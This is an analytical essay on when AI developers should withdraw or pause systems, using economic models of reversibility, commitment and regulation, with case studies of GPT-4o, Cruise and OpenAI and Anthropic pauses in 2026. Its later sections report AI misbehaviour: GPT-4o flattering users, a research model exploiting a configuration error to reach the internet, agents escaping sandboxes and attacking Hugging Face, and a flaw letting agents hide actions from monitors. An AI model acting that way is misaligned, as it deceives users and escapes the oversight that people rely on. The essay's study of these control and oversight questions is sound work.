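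*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) derives this gap for a firm whose selling price changes at random. The firm should enter only when the price exceeds its variable cost plus the interest on the cost of entry. It should leave only when the price is below its variable cost minus the interest on the cost of exit, which corresponds to the 0.2 in the running example. Between these limits the firm should carry on as before, so its behaviour depends on its past, which economists call hysteresis. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses the same theory to explain why real firms stay in business for long periods while making losses.

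Uncertainty widens the gap between the limits for starting and stopping more than interest alone would, because the firm may regret either decision. Suppose in the running example that two periods remain, and that the developer will learn after the first whether the system is sound, even if no one uses it. Suppose also that a developer that has withdrawn a sound system can relaunch it at no cost. With k at 2, the limit for starting falls from 10 percent to 8.5 percent, and the limit for stopping rises from 20.5 percent to 25.4 percent.

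*Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (Abel and Eberly, 1996) applies similar reasoning to how much a firm should invest when it can resell equipment only for less than the purchase price. The firm should buy more when the return on additional equipment rises above an upper limit, sell when the return falls below a lower limit, and otherwise do nothing. A developer at a gate faces much the same choice: widen access, withdraw it or hold it steady. Holding access at the same scale for months may therefore be the right decision.

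Even a small gap between the two prices has a large effect. In the working-paper version of *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996), the firm's limits are then closer to those for a completely irreversible investment than to those for one it can reverse freely. A short calculation for an AI release shows why. Let y be the net benefit of another period of release, which changes at random with variance σ² per period. Let G(y) be how much more the system is worth in use than withdrawn. If k is small, interest hardly matters, and between the limits

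G″ = −2y/σ².

Suppose the developer starts at y = h and stops at y = −h. Starting is free, so G(h) = 0, and stopping costs k, so G(−h) = −k. Smooth pasting, the condition for the best threshold in the earlier investment model, requires G′ = 0 at both points. This gives G′ = (h² − y²)/σ², and adding up G′ from −h to h gives 4h³/(3σ²) = k, or

h = (3σ²k/4)^(1/3).

Because of the cube root, reducing the reversal cost to an eighth of its size only halves the gap between starting and stopping.

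The running example lacks this property. Raising k from 0 to 1 lowers the limit for starting only from 10 percent to 9.2 percent, because the uncertainty ends after one period and the developer changes its mind at most once. The example fits a hidden flaw that is either present or not. Dixit's assumption is closer to a danger that keeps changing as attackers find new methods and users find new purposes. A developer facing such a danger should treat even a small reversal cost as important.

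### False alarms

A real alarm misses some flaws and sometimes goes off when the system has none. Suppose that an alarm catches 90 percent of flaws and the probability of a flaw is 8 percent before it goes off. If the alarm also goes off for 10 percent of systems without a flaw, hearing it raises that probability to 44 percent. If it goes off for 20 percent of them, the probability rises only to 28 percent. With k at 2 and one period left, the developer should withdraw the system when the probability of a flaw is above 30 percent, so it should act on the more reliable alarm and ignore the less reliable one.

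Let a be the share of flawed systems that trip the alarm and f the share of sound ones. A policy of withdrawing after every alarm is worth

δ[μa(d − b − k) − (1 − μ)f(b + k)].

The last term is the loss from withdrawing a sound system, which includes both the benefit b and k. If the total is negative, the developer should ignore the alarm, and the exit is worth nothing.

| Sound systems that trip the alarm | Probability of a flaw after an alarm | Value of the exit if k = 0 | Value of the exit if k = 2 |
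|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.42 | 0 |

False alarms do little damage when withdrawal is free, but at a moderate reversal cost they can make the exit worthless. One remedy is to confirm the alarm before acting. If a second, independent check with the same error rates as the worse alarm also finds a problem, the probability of a flaw rises to 64 percent. The exit is then worth 0.31 when k is 2, provided the confirmation comes quickly. A second check that makes the same mistakes as the first, as two classifiers trained on the same data might, would add much less.

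### What makes up the reversal cost

The most important component of k is continued use after withdrawal. If a share ρ of users keep copies that the developer cannot reach, a flawed system still causes a net loss of 9ρ in the second period. For published weights, ρ may be close to 1, which puts k close to 9. Even if a tenth of users gave up the system when the developer asked them to, the exit would be worth only about 0.065. For a model run on the developer's own servers, ρ can be zero.

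Withdrawing a system does more harm when users depend on it. A business that has built a product on a model must find and test a replacement, and may have to close temporarily. In hospitals or emergency services, a sudden withdrawal could cause deaths. These harms occur whether the system turns out to be flawed or sound.

A system's output can also keep causing harm after the system is withdrawn. Withdrawing a coding assistant does not remove its insecure code from other companies' software. Such harm arises mainly if the system really was flawed, so after a false alarm it matters less than the disruption to users.

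To take account of this difference, let r be the cost of disruption and h the harm that a flawed system still does after withdrawal. With one period left, the developer should stop when the probability of a flaw exceeds

(b + r)/(d − h).

If the reversal cost of 2 is all disruption, the limit is 30 percent, as before. If it is all leftover harm, the limit is 12.5 percent, and if it is half disruption and half leftover harm, the limit is about 22 percent. A developer that knows only the total could therefore withdraw far too late.

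Harm that is over by the time of the decision does not belong in k. It was a reason not to release the system, but neither withdrawing nor continuing can undo it. The same is true of compensation the developer already owes.

The reversal cost usually grows with time. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expect dependence on a model to increase as more people adopt it and use it for more sensitive purposes. They contrast this with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days, when few people relied on either. In the running example with one period left, each increase of 1 in k raises the stopping limit by ten percentage points if the increase is all disruption. The developer should therefore stop when the probability of a flaw exceeds 20 percent at k = 1, but only when it reaches 90 percent at k =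 8.

A rising cost of withdrawal can also be a reason to withdraw early, even when the release has a positive expected value. Suppose the probability of a flaw is 9 percent, withdrawal is free now but will cost 2 next period, and the developer will know by then whether the system is flawed, even if it withdraws now. Staying is worth 0.757, while withdrawing now and relaunching if the system proves sound is worth 0.819. In *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, Weeds (1999) derives a comparable result for research projects with unpredictable outcomes, which a firm may abandon while it still expects a profit.

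### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI made two withdrawals involving its language model GPT-4o within four months, the first easy and the second difficult. On 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update to the model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

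The update was easy to reverse because OpenAI ran every copy and still had the previous version. Few people had probably come to depend on the update in four days. But the rollback could not undo the effects of any advice that people had already acted on, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. A larger trial of the same kind would hardly have helped. The model's flaw was that it pleased users too much, so it was likely to do well in a test that relied heavily on whether they were pleased. A slower rollout might have helped more. OpenAI noticed complaints within two days of the release. If a release to a tenth of its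 users would have produced the same complaints, nine-tenths of the exposure was unnecessary.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that users had no transition period. Some used GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and emotional conversation, and said GPT-5 was no substitute. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, attributes the anger to the new router, which chose a model for each request. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

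OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it had found a new danger. The protest still shows how hard the model had become to withdraw after 15 months. The comparison with April is inexact because users then got back a version they knew, whereas the August removal took one away. Still, if OpenAI had discovered a serious danger in GPT-4o that summer, it would have faced much the same resistance.

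GPT-4o's faults probably made it harder to withdraw. OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor, who pointed out that an AI company should be careful with people who seek personal advice, but that suddenly removing a system they rely on can also hurt them. Making people dependent on a system harms them while they use it and also makes the system harder to withdraw.

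On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had already given newer models a warmer style and more settings for tone, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025 would still be 700,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another revolt, partly over the successor's colder personality, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

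OpenAI made the final withdrawal easier by offering a replacement and waiting for use to fall. It could take six months because it did not consider the model an urgent danger. The exit was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that other companies' software can still reach the model through the API, the interface that OpenAI sells to developers, so some users may have moved to other chat services that offer it.

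### Cruise and the cost of coming back

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service throughout the United States.

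Cruise stopped its cars within days and corrected the fault in only a few weeks, recalling 950 cars in November 2023 to change how the software responded after a collision. But it had lost the trust of regulators and the public, and in 2024 it returned to the roads only with people behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than 10 billion dollars on it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

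The reversal cost includes the difficulty of relaunching the system as well as that of switching it off. In a longer version of the running example, a false alarm that keeps a sound system out of use for five periods loses about 4.1 in benefits instead of 1. Developers should therefore find out in advance what a regulator would require before a relaunch. Honest reporting after an accident also helps make a relaunch easier. A regulator may stop a release that the developer would have continued, so the developer does not fully control the exit or the reversal cost.

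### Preparing to withdraw

In 2023, researchers had published very little about what to do if a dangerous model was already in use. That year, O'Brien and colleagues adapted methods from cybersecurity and proposed that developers prepare a range of "deployment corrections". Developers could exclude particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, prohibit certain uses or shut the model down. Companies already had some of these tools. OpenAI, for example, had blocked access from Italy and withdrawn an inaccurate detector of AI-written text. The proposal does not cover models with published weights.

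These smaller corrections matter because an alarm often leaves the developer too unsure to withdraw the system. After the worse of the two alarms above, the probability of a flaw was 28 percent. Continuing unchanged would have an expected loss of 1.8, compared with a loss of 2 from withdrawal. Suppose a filter could remove 80 percent of the harm and 20 percent of the benefit. The next period would then be worth about 0.24 (0.8 − 0.28 × 2), which is better than continuing unchanged or withdrawing.

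*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) builds a similar distinction into a mathematical model of how companies time their releases. A company can make a cheap "patch", which is easy to reverse, or a costly "pivot" to something such as a new base model. In the model, debt can distort the timing of pivots but does not affect the timing of patches. The model also implies that companies will publish less about a system's performance and safety just before a major change. If so, outsiders would have the least new information shortly before the decisions that are hardest to reverse. Buhai proposes testing these predictions with release notes and safety reports.

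O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovery. Preparation includes setting thresholds. One of their example thresholds is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then hold an emergency meeting and limit the model to customers whose safety depends on it. Everyone else would go back to the previous generation until the developer had fixed the problem. Affected customers need fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and their contracts should allow the developer to impose corrections.

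In the running example, preparation that reduces k from 5 to 2 is worth 0.216 when the probability of a flaw is 8 percent, slightly more than the expected net benefit of the whole first period. At 15 percent, it is worth almost twice as much, provided the developer still wants to release the system. The developer has to do this work before release, when the exit may seem least necessary.

O'Brien and colleagues also consider who should be able to order a correction. Software can block a dangerous answer before it reaches the user, whereas a person would be too slow. People are still needed for dangers that no one foresaw. The group cites Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. Letting more people order corrections makes a company less likely to miss a flaw, but it can increase false alarms, and too many alarms can lead staff to ignore them. Wider authority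 therefore suits temporary corrections that cause little disruption better than a full withdrawal.

A fallback may fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. In one scenario from the 2023 paper, a rival's model leaks and attackers use it to defeat another company's filters. The company considers keeping the service open for trusted customers, but attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it closes the service to everyone. Returning to an older model would not help if the same attack worked on it too.

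*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) took up these corrections and stressed that they depend on continuous logging and monitoring. OpenAI used several of the same elements in its response to the April 2025 update, first making a quick partial correction and then rolling the update back fully. It then committed to treating behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even small changes.

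The later retirements were more gradual. Business customers kept some GPT-5 models for six days longer than other users, and the API continued to offer the models that had left ChatGPT. These arrangements make it easier to withdraw a model, but they do not determine when OpenAI would withdraw one because it was dangerous. OpenAI's account of the April rollback does not specify a level of complaints or harm that would trigger a withdrawal, and a developer without such a threshold can delay withdrawing a system even when doing so would be easy.

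## Conditional commitment: deciding in advance when to stop

A developer that has prepared to withdraw a system still has to decide when to do it. It can decide early by making a conditional commitment, a promise to act in a stated way if a stated condition holds. For example, it might promise to withdraw a system if a test shows that the system helps people make pathogens. People often continue for too long with something they have started, and a plan that suits a developer before release may no longer suit it afterwards. These problems can justify giving up a choice in advance, although doing so seems to contradict the earlier sections on the value of keeping choices open.

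### Persisting with a failing project

The psychologist Barry Staw tested the first of these problems in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should get extra research money, while the others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All then heard how the chosen division had done and split another 20 million dollars between the two. Students who saw their own choice fail gave it 13.1 million on average. Those who saw a predecessor's choice fail gave it 9.4 million, and those whose own choice had succeeded gave it 9.2 million. Staw called this pattern escalation of commitment.

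Later evidence is mixed. In *Escalation Bias* (1993), Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek ran seven comparisons with 365 subjects and found little sign of the bias. Sleesman and colleagues pooled many earlier experiments in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and concluded that, on average, people persist more when they were responsible for the first decision. Data from real companies also support this. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised more of their bad loans after their senior managers had changed.

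Persistence can also be reasonable. With a reversal cost of 2 and one period left, the developer in the running example should keep the system in use until the probability of a flaw exceeds 30 percent. Escalation raises that limit without justification. When the evidence arrives, the person who launched the system may decide that 44 percent is tolerable too, and can always claim that customers depend on the system more than anyone expected. Writing the limit down before launch makes it harder to move unnoticed. Simonson and Staw (1992) tested this remedy in *Deescalation Strategies* and found that people who had set minimum targets in advance put less money into a failing product. People also invested less when they were judged by how they made the decision rather than by its outcome. The bank study suggests that someone who did not decide to release the system should decide whether to stop.

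### A promise that its maker will want to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a decision-maker without any such bias may need to be bound to a plan. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is worth the money, and the government builds the dams. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan is best when the government makes it but the government will later want to abandon it.

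An AI developer's customers can be in the same position as the house builders. Suppose an alarm has raised the probability of a flaw to 44 percent and one period remains, so continuing has an expected loss of 3.4. Withdrawing has a loss of 2 if customers have prepared fallbacks and 5 if they have not, so the developer should withdraw only if they have. Customers who expect the developer to continue have no reason to pay for fallbacks, and because they have none, the developer continues. If it could bind itself to withdraw, customers would prepare fallbacks, and the loss would be 2 plus the cost of the fallbacks, instead of 3.4.

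A binding commitment matters more when the developer bears only part of the harm. Suppose a flaw has come to light, withdrawal costs 2 (k = 2), and another period of use would bring a benefit of 1 and harm of 10. Society would lose 9 from continued use and 2 from withdrawal, so withdrawal is better by 7. A developer that receives the whole benefit and pays the whole withdrawal cost, but bears only a quarter of the harm, loses 1.5 by continuing (2.5 − 1) and 2 by withdrawing, so it continues. It would withdraw if continuing carried a penalty above 0.5, or if its share of the harm were above 30 percent.

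Such a developer may still want to accept the penalty beforehand. Suppose a regulator puts the probability of a flaw at 12 percent and only a full release can reveal it. The regulator forbids the release if the developer would never withdraw, because the release is then worth −0.38 to society. It allows the release if the developer is certain to withdraw a flawed system, which raises the value to 0.38. The developer expects to gain 1.28 from a release with a binding promise to withdraw, and nothing if the regulator refuses, so it wants to make the promise even though it will want to break it if a flaw appears. The penalty makes the promise believable, and the developer never pays it because it prefers to withdraw. If the developer expects to escape punishment half the time, the penalty must exceed 1 instead of 0.5.

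### What a fixed trigger cannot take into account

The main argument against binding is that a rule written today cannot take account of information that nobody foresaw. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses this conflict for a person who wants to save, expects to be tempted to spend, and also expects some genuine needs that no outsider can verify. A rigid savings plan stops the person from giving in to temptation but also from meeting those needs, while complete freedom allows both. Under a fairly broad condition on how the needs vary, the best arrangement is to set a minimum level of saving and let the person choose freely above it. The person may not go below the minimum for any reason.

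In the running example, with k at 2 and the more reliable alarm from the previous section, a fixed rule to withdraw after every alarm is worth 0.21 more than never withdrawing. Suppose the developer can investigate after an alarm and find out whether the flaw is real. If it acts in society's interest, leaving it free to decide is worth 0.45, because it never withdraws a sound system. If it bears only a quarter of the harm, it never withdraws, and its freedom is worth nothing to society. The fixed rule is therefore better unless the chance that the developer will act in society's interest is above about 45 percent.

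The fixed rule is worth −0.04 with the less reliable alarm, which goes off for 20 percent of sound systems. Binding even an untrustworthy developer to that alarm would therefore do slightly more harm than good.

A compromise is to commit in advance only to the first response. The developer must pause as soon as the alarm goes off, and may resume once someone else confirms that the alarm was false. If the check is quick and accurate, this comes close to the full 0.45 whatever the developer's motives. Finding the right person to check is difficult, because the people who know a system best usually work for the company that built it.

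### The parts of a conditional commitment

A promise to stop is binding only to the extent that its terms are definite. Seven terms matter, and a rule from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) illustrates them. The rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by trial and reward, when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as the company's Sol model.

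| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's rule of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | what has to happen | a likely violation of a critical security boundary |
| Measurement | how anyone finds out | detectors that inspect the model's internal activity, then automated investigators |
| Action | what the maker must do | pause the activity |
| Deadline | how soon | if staff cannot rule out a real violation within 30 minutes |
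| Judge | who decides whether the condition holds | the safety, security and research teams |
| Penalty | what a breach costs | none stated |
| Escape clause | when the promise no longer applies | none stated |

This rule calls for a pause when there is doubt. That is sensible for a training run, which can resume within hours, so a false alarm does little harm. The rule is weaker on who decides and what happens if teams don't pause. The research team whose work would stop is among those deciding, and OpenAI says only that the teams are "expected" to pause.

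OpenAI went further on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for structured arguments that a training run is safe. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers should review each safety argument, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety argument and any incident response in their performance reviews. This is a mild penalty, and its effect depends on what the reviews reward. Managers who expect blame for a failed run have a reason to deny that it is failing, so Simonson and Staw's results support judging them by how they handled the alert.

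### Leaving a deployment and leaving a promise

The exit option discussed earlier lets a developer withdraw a system, while an escape clause releases it from a commitment under specified conditions. A promise to stop is easier to keep when the system is easy to withdraw, but an escape clause that is easy to invoke makes the promise easier to abandon.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explained why governments put escape clauses into trade treaties. A government that promises low tariffs cannot foresee when a struggling industry will put it under heavy political pressure. If the treaty is rigid, a government under that pressure breaks it and cooperation collapses. With an escape clause, the government can raise the tariff for a time, accept a penalty such as compensating its trading partners, and then return to the agreement. Governments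 are therefore more willing to sign, and the treaty lasts longer. The penalty has to be high enough to deter governments from using the clause in ordinary times, but low enough that they prefer using it to breaking the treaty.

The same holds for a promise to withdraw a flawed system. Suppose that withdrawal usually costs 2, but in one case in ten hospitals have come to depend on the system and withdrawal costs 12. In that emergency, society prefers to keep the flawed system for another period, at a loss of 9, while the hospitals find a replacement. The developer that bears a quarter of the harm gains 0.5 by keeping the system in the ordinary case and 10.5 in the emergency. If using the escape clause costs the developer between 0.5 and 10.5, it will withdraw the system in the ordinary case and keep it in the emergency, as society prefers. If the clause costs less than 0.5, the developer will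 always use it and the promise will have no effect, while if it costs more than 10.5, the developer will withdraw the system even when hospitals depend on it.

An escape clause makes a promise more credible if the maker loses something by using it and the promise applies again afterwards. The clause makes the promise meaningless if the maker alone decides whether there is an emergency and loses nothing by declaring one.

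### A speed limit that needs no promise

A regulator could also look for a rule that it will never want to change. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, derive one from a model that combines learning by deploying with learning by waiting. In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and information about which grows with both scale and time. Some of that information may require both, such as evidence of a side effect that appears only after long use. The firm knows everything the regulator knows, and perhaps more.

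The firm also favors the technology more than society does. If v is society's payoff, the firm's is g(v), where g is increasing and convex and g(0) = 0. The developer that bears a quarter of the harm fits this description. It gains as much as society from a sound system but loses only 1.5 from a flawed one, a sixth of society's loss of 9.

The regulator may tax, subsidise or forbid any path of development. It doesn't know what the firm will learn or how biased the firm is, so it judges each policy by the worst case. The best policy works as follows:

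1. In each period, the regulator calculates how far it would scale the technology if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information.
2. The firm may go up to that level without paying anything, and may not go beyond it.
3. The regulator recalculates the level as it learns more.

This is the adaptive speed limit. To see why no policy can guarantee more, suppose that the firm turns out to know nothing extra. The regulator then cannot do better than by controlling the technology itself. The harder part is to show that the speed limit always guarantees at least this much. The firm might stay below the limit, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that whenever it does so, society gains too:

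society's gain from the slower path ≥ (firm's gain from the slower path) / g′(0),

where g′(0) is the slope of g just above zero. The developer in the example, looking at one period, would hold back only at a flaw probability above 40 percent, while society would already want it to hold back above 10 percent. Society therefore has no reason to regret the developer's caution, and the limit deals with its excessive confidence.

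The running example is simpler than this model but gives a rough idea of the numbers. If the developer cannot withdraw the system and the first users reveal the most about it, the limit in the first period is the best first stage found earlier, 16 percent of users. In the second period, the developer may release to everyone if there was no alarm, and to no new users if there was one. These limits are worth at least 0.73 to society. If the developer privately knew from the start whether the system was flawed, it would not release a flawed one at all, and the same limits would be worth 0.98.

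A tax alone cannot give such a guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, modeled learning by deploying on its own and found that a tax proportional to development allows unlimited losses in the worst case. The best policy in their model is a fixed fee with a hard quota. The danger they identify is "weak optimism", in which the absence of disasters keeps the firm just confident enough to continue when society would stop. In the running example, a developer that puts the probability of a flaw at 39 percent would continue, although society's expected loss from each period of full release is then 2.9.

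Several policies share the speed limit's guarantee. A regulator could, for example, combine the same limit with a subsidy that grows as the firm approaches it. But the regulator would later want to remove the subsidy, because it discourages a firm with private bad news from stopping early. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust to the firm's unknown information and preferences. The regulator doesn't have to commit in advance, because it would choose the adaptive limit in every period anyway.

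This depends on the regulator wanting what society wants, both now and later. A company that sets its own limit will recalculate it using its own share of the harm. The regulator must also be able to observe the scale of the technology and stop the firm from exceeding the limit. The model has only one firm, which must be biased toward stopping too late. A firm that received a tenth of the benefit and bore half of the harm would stop too early, and no upper limit could make it continue. The model also assumes that the technology can never be scaled back, so it can't be used to decide when to withdraw a system.

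Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if people can also make a harmful technology safe over time. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026 they thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An adaptive limit is meant to respond to such events, which a fixed-length pause chosen in 2023 could not have done.

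### What developers promised

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky described the form most developers' promises have taken. If a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place and will delay deployment or development until it has them. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can agree on the promise, because it requires little of anyone until one does.

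Anthropic published the first prominent policy of this kind in September 2023. It promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. The policy had an escape clause for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would consult governments before using the clause and make its case publicly as far as possible. The clause was fairly good by Rosendorff and Milner's standard, because the emergency was narrowly defined and invoking the clause would have been embarrassing.

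Anthropic gave up the pledge by rewriting the policy in February 2026, not by using this clause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer can rewrite any voluntary policy in this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies all set conditions for halting development, and that developers might update them as they learned more about the risks.

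Amending a promise can be a sensible response to new information, or it can be the change of mind that the promise was supposed to prevent. One way to tell is to look at what changed. If researchers had found that the models were less dangerous than they feared, a weaker promise would have been a response to new information. Anthropic's new condition concerns its competitive position, which affects how much it would lose by pausing more than how dangerous its models are. There is a serious argument that a company achieves little by pausing while less careful rivals continue, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too and could have included the condition from the start.

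OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A system at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A system at the Critical level could open new routes, and also needs safeguards during development. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), which relays a TechCrunch article, OpenAI may relax these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

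The public admission gives OpenAI a reason to avoid using this clause, and the conditions limit when it can. But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold, and the clause has no rule for when the original requirements return. The company could also change its policy without using the clause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI's April 2025 list of policy changes left out the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models.

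The law can penalize developers for breaking commitments that would otherwise be voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. That act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation. The fine is small compared with the cost of stopping. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts said that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone probably cost between 4 and 15 million dollars. The act also lets a developer amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

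In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. No new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current practice. A model now goes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. These reviews are gates in the sense used here, and the first comes before OpenAI's own employees use the model for practical work. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the people judging the model still belong to the organisation whose model is under review.

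### The pauses of July to September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined the affected workloads one by one. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes. OpenAI did not say that the pause was based on any existing rule.

OpenAI also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, a pause it announced on 18 August. In September, OpenAI said that the pause had carried out its commitment to slow or stop development when proceeding would pose an unacceptable risk. That commitment has no measurable condition, so a shorter pause or none would also have been compatible with it. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, to gather more evidence from smaller runs, and restarted it on 28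 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

One part of the summer's restrictions did follow a written rule fairly closely. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The framework of April 2025 requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, and OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. It acted on preliminary evidence, before it was certain that Astra had reached the Critical level. The burden was considerable, since monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

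In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI's August rule would have required the company to pause that activity if staff could not dismiss the alert. OpenAI stopped far more than any published rule required, including all training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

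Outsiders had little part in that decision. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety arguments three days before training resumed, when the framework to make them a formal requirement was still unfinished.

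Anthropic reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It also delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic described this delay as independent of any safety incident. In February, the company had dropped its pledge to pause, so it was probably not keeping a promise in either case.

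Both companies therefore stopped more than their published promises required, which is evidence against the view that only binding rules will make a developer pause. The evidence is limited because the public seldom hears about occasions when a company considered pausing and continued. Most of these pauses also followed attacks on outside organisations, which could complain, and a danger without an identifiable victim might not have produced the same response. A written trigger would not have helped until someone noticed the problem, and Anthropic took until the end of July to disclose breaches that dated back to April.

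Rules written in advance would probably have made the most difference to how the pauses ended. A developer that has paused loses money and time every day, so its judgement that the system is now safe deserves more suspicion than its decision to stop. The rules could have specified what evidence was enough to resume and which outsider had to confirm it.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limits could rise as safeguards improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold would be mainly whether the developer can reliably monitor its model.

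The proposal is most specific about measurement. It would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them.

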